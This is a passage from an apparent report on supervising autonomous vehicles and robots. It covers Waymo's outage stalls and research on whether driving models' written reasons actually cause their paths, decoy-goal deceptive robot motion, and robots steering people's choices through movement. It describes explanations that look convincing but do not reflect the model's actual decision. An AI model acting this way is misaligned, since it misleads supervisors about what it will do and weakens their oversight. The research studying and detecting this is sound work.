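Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number due to the backlog.

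Some accounts gave the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. But The Voice of San Francisco reports that, according to a Waymo spokesperson, just over 800 cars had entered the outage zone, so some stopped more than once.

The delays still had serious effects. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The backlog had therefore spread from the cars' requests to the phone line for getting the cars moved.

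Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the software and its management were closely connected, because the cars' cautious programming generated the requests, and the company had to provide enough people to answer them or take cars off the road sooner. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operations.

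More operators would not have solved every problem. An article from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move certain cars first. Staff could see this on a map of the stopped cars, especially if it marked those blocking other cars or an emergency vehicle, but not in a queue that treats each request separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as having no power, so its cars need fewer confirmations. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its operators are and can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis.

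Reducing confirmations lets the same team support more cars but removes a human check at junctions where the lights have failed. Taking cars off the road keeps that check but leaves people without rides, and it works only if the company acts before the cars are stuck. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives could not say how many staff they had added for surges. A California law requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds and sets a compliance deadline of 1 July 2026.

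## Whether the displayed intent is the real one

A remote operator who approves a car's plan assumes that the car will carry out the plan on the screen. Every display of intent depends on a similar assumption. A signal helps a supervisor only if it is based on whatever actually controls the machine, since otherwise it can be wrong even when it is early and clear.

### How a signal and the controls come apart

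A display can show the wrong intent if it takes its information from a different module than the one controlling the machine. Suppose a delivery robot's indicator lights follow its route planner, but a collision-avoidance program can override the planner. The planner chooses a left turn, so the left light flashes. Then a cyclist appears on the left, and the collision-avoidance program steers the robot right. Both programs have worked correctly, but anyone who relied on the light will have looked at the wrong side of the robot.

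The plan can also change after the machine has shown it. Many planners choose a new path several times a second, and two paths with nearly equal scores can look very different to a person. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) studied Drive-JEPA, a neural network that proposes 32 paths for a car and picks one. It scored 44.6 out of 100 on a test of how smoothly each plan continues the previous one. Adding a program that takes the previous plan into account raised the score to about 75. The test is meant to measure passengers' comfort, but unsteady plans would also make a path displayed on a screen jump about. Designers can make plans steadier, but the car must still be able to change its plan if a child runs into the road.

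The third cause is a learned controller with no explicit goal to report. A conventional planner stores its goal and next manoeuvre as data that a display can read. An end-to-end network computes a path from camera images, and none of the values it calculates along the way has a label such as "overtake the van". Developers can train the network to write a reason as well, but the reason is a second output, and the path may not depend on it.

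### Cars that write down their reasons

Vision-language-action models are networks that produce both text and movement from camera images. A prominent example is Alpamayo-R1 (Nvidia, 2025), which writes a short explanation, for instance that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers, and plans about six seconds of driving.

A language model writes the explanation, and a second network computes the path from the language model's internal state. That state contains information from the images and the car's recent motion as well as the explanation. The second network could therefore compute a good path from the images alone, without using the explanation.

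Nvidia measures whether the text and the path agree. One program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and another works out the intended manoeuvre from the text. The result is 1 if they match in both speed and direction. It is 0 if they do not, or if the program cannot interpret the text. Nvidia used this score, along with others, as a reward in further training of a small version of the model:

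| What the further training rewarded | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Agreement of reason and path (0–1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only good reasons improved the explanations but made them less accurate descriptions of the car's own driving. This is a problem for supervisors, who would probably find the text more convincing even though it was less informative.

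Rewarding agreement solved much of the problem, but a score of 0.85 still means about one reason in seven did not match the path. At that rate, a car that displayed a new reason every ten seconds would show 54 mismatches an hour. The score could also be too high, because it uses the same matching rule that the training rewarded. The model may partly have learned to write phrases that the program can interpret.

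### Agreement without cause

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between written reasoning that is functional, meaning it improves the driving, and reasoning that is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model actually chose its action. A faithful reason has to agree with the action, but agreement does not prove that a reason is faithful. For example, a passenger who says "slowing down for the lorry" whenever the driver brakes may always be right, but has no influence on the car.

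Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason influences its action by changing the reason and seeing whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's own text and had the model compute the path again. One edit changed a decision to nudge left around a stopped truck into a decision to nudge right. Others deleted the text or replaced it with rows of dots.

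A model might react to any new wording, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

They then compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Changing the meaning had the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5, a later Nvidia model, where rewriting the decision had 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. In ORION, the same edit had no more effect than a paraphrase. In a third model, AutoVLA, removing the text had more effect than changing its meaning (19 per cent compared with 8 per cent on one set of scenes).

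Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison, because the new text may have required only a small change in the path. Nudging around a truck, for example, may move a car less than a metre. ORION's result is harder to explain this way, since reversing a decision should at least have shifted the path in the corresponding direction.

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited reasons. In scenes where a model wrote that it would move left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on.

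| Model and set of scenes | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. But the check may be unfair to them, because a car that nudges left around a van on a right-hand bend will still end up on the right. The Alpamayo-R1 result does not contradict Nvidia's score of 0.85, because Manalu and colleagues say their version lacked the reward-based training. Alpamayo-1.5 had such training, but its paths matched no more often.

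AutoVLA's stated reasons usually gave the correct direction, but changing their meaning had little effect on the path. A supervisor could therefore use the text to predict the next turn, but it is an unreliable guide to what the car will do once circumstances change. If the stated reason for a move is a parked van, the car may still make the same move when the van is gone.

The researchers tested this kind of change by editing the images to remove the object named in a model's explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

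*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately 13 models predicted the car's path with how accurately they answered questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The two had almost no correlation (r = −0.1), and the model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. Good explanations are therefore poor evidence that a model drives well, though the result does not show whether any one model uses the reasons it gives.

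In a single scene, they also gave Alpamayo-1.5 several reasons that called for incompatible actions, and its path did not change. This shows that the text does not always affect the path, but the edits by Manalu and colleagues suggest that the text has some influence on average.

These tests require text that researchers can edit. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Developers can save time by moving the reasoning into the network's hidden states, but this makes it harder to check whether the faster model still reasons the way its training examples did.

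### When people keep trusting a wrong signal

A misleading signal would do less harm if people quickly stopped relying on it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call it overtrust when people trust the automation more than its capabilities justify, and distrust when they trust it less. Trust should also change when those capabilities change. A driver who trusts an assisted car equally in sunshine and in snow may have the right level of trust on average but will rely on the car too much in snow.

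Lee and See distinguish between trust based on a machine's performance and trust based on understanding how it works. A written reason for the machine's action appears to offer that understanding. If the reason does not reflect how the machine actually chose the action, a long run of good driving will not expose the problem, because the driver sees a sensible explanation and a sensible action every time.

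*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) shows that people may follow a machine even after seeing it fail. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly, making a detour into another room on the way. The researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. Participants could leave the way they had come in or follow the robot's directions to a different exit. All 26 followed the robot. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

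The participants may have assumed that nobody would put them in real danger during an experiment. They also could not know which exit was safe in the main test, so following the robot was not clearly a mistake. In the same research group's earlier experiments in virtual buildings, people were less willing to follow a robot after it made a mistake. The result does not show that people generally ignore a robot's errors, but it is a good reason not to count on supervisors to disregard a bad signal under pressure.

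### Motion that suggests the wrong goal

A planner for legible motion looks for a path that makes the robot's true goal probable early. In Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, the same formula produces deceptive motion when the planner maximises the probability of a decoy goal instead:

deceptive path = the path that maximises ∫ P(G_decoy | path up to t) dt

In the earlier worked example, a robot's hand was moving towards the right-hand of two goals. Bending its path to the right through (2.5, 2.5) raised the probability of the true goal to 0.86 at that point. If the path bends through (−2.5, 2.5) instead, the probability of the true goal there is 0.14. The hand then has to cross back to the right, which makes the path 12.84 units long, 23 per cent longer than the straight line. An observer who reasons as the model assumes would favour the wrong goal for the first 60 per cent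 of the movement.

Dragan also planned paths that switched between suggesting one goal and the other, and ambiguous paths that kept both goals about equally likely. In an online test with 313 people, the decoy path misled viewers most, followed by the ambiguous path. A decoy path for the arm of the robot HERB also misled viewers. Some still thought the arm was reaching for the wrong bottle even after it turned away from it. One said the robot was just trying to get "the correct angle and hand opening".

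In a further experiment, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle HERB would take and grab it first. After two rounds of predictable motion, the robot moved deceptively, and people's trust in it fell significantly. But only seven thought the deception was intentional, and some of the others thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. A supervisor could make the same assumption about a robot that is heading for the wrong object.

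A robot can also mislead people without its designer intending it. In Dragan's collaboration experiment, one participant felt the robot had "tricked" them when using a planner that took no account of observers. A designer can catch such cases by using the formula to calculate how probable each goal looks along an ordinary path, then rejecting paths that point strongly to the wrong one.

### When informing becomes persuading

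A robot can also use its motion to change what a person does. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, tested this in a task where a person carried an object to one of four places and a robot came to meet them. The robot predicted which place the person was heading for and identified the place nearest to itself. If these differed, it aimed for a point between them:

aim = γ × robot's nearest place + (1 − γ) × person's predicted place

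The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the directions the person and robot would have to travel. If the two places are 2 metres apart and γ is 0.75, the robot aims half a metre to one side of the place it prefers. Its heading therefore shows which place it prefers but does not point exactly at either one.

Thirty people took part. In 54 per cent of the relevant trials, the person set off towards one place but switched to another that was nearer the robot, without the robot speaking. In 30 per cent, the robot gave way and went to the person's predicted place, and in 16 per cent it slowed down and asked the person to choose. Participants rated the robot's solutions more highly than those of two versions that only followed or predicted their movements. But the trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, so the higher ratings do not show that the robot's suggestions saved time.

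A robot's motion informs people if it shows what the robot will do regardless of their decision, and starts to persuade them when the planner chooses it to change that decision. By this standard, the robot's first movement only suggested a goal, because in 30 per cent of trials the robot later abandoned that goal. People could not tell from the robot's heading alone whether it was suggesting a goal or had already committed to one.

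Such an offer is probably harmless when two partners are choosing where to meet, but it is more of a problem when the person's job is to judge the robot's plan. If a warehouse robot needs approval to take a shortcut and starts rolling towards it while it waits, a supervisor who objects has to stop a movement that has already begun, which may feel harder than refusing a request. A designer can avoid this by keeping the robot still until the supervisor answers, or by using different signals for a proposal and a commitment. Bo and colleagues plan to study how a reduced sense of responsibility may affect people's decisions.

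### Taking the signal from the executed plan

A fairly simple fix for the delivery robot's misleading light is to make it follow the command that reaches the wheels after any override, so that it switches to the right when the collision-avoidance program steers right. But this command may come only a moment before the movement. A signal from the route planner comes earlier but is less certain. A display could show both, for instance with a dashed line for the plan and a solid line for the part the robot has committed to.

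For learned controllers, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the reasons from a rule-based planner. The planner records the constraints, safety checks and scores that led to its path, and a program turns this record into text. The text and path then become training examples for a vision-language-action model. The text is faithful to the planner's reasons, but the trained model could learn to reproduce both the text and the path without using one to produce the other.

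Jain and colleagues instead let the text directly constrain the car's path. One model writes a list of facts about the scene, such as a red light and the distance to its stop line. A fixed rule then removes any path that contradicts those facts, such as one that crosses the line when the light is red. An investigator can therefore look up the recorded cause of every change to the path.

A reason can be the real cause of an action and still be factually wrong. The rule changed the path in 1,221 moments of simulated and recorded driving, but the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40 per cent of them. The rule raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. It scored 2.0 points higher than a control that changed the path at the same moments without using any facts, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts themselves may not have helped. With perfectly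 accurate facts, the rule beat a matching control by 3.6 points, a statistically significant difference. The text also missed about a third of red lights in real images, and when a fact is missing, the path doesn't change and no message appears.

### Checking the record and showing doubt

A company can log each signal with the plan behind it and the action that followed, then count the mismatches. The log should separate signals that were wrong when shown from those that became wrong when the plan changed, because the first kind points to a faulty display and the second may be unavoidable. Recorded data revealed a similar mismatch in the BlueCruise investigation, where the monitoring system had classified a driver as attentive when the driver was mostly looking at a screen.

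Foutter and colleagues turned such checks into a training method. Their program, Pinocchio, checks five links, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated justification. On German roads, a driving model trained with Pinocchio's scores produced fully consistent outputs 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4 per cent higher. Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and judged the final outputs, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's tendencies.

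The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio gave both an appropriate reason and an appropriate path in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90 per cent of scenes.

Consistency checks also cannot detect a model that computes its path independently of its stated reason but always writes a reason that matches. Detecting this requires experiments like those of Manalu and colleagues, in which someone edits the reason to see whether the path changes. Developers can run these experiments before release, but a supervisor cannot run them on a moving car.

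Showing uncertainty can help when the machine has not settled on one plan. In its tests, Nvidia had Alpamayo-R1 generate six possible paths for each scene. If four went left and two went right, a screen could show both directions, and the supervisor would know to watch more closely. But like the dashboard displays of uncertainty, this screen would show none if the model misinterpreted the scene in the same way each time.
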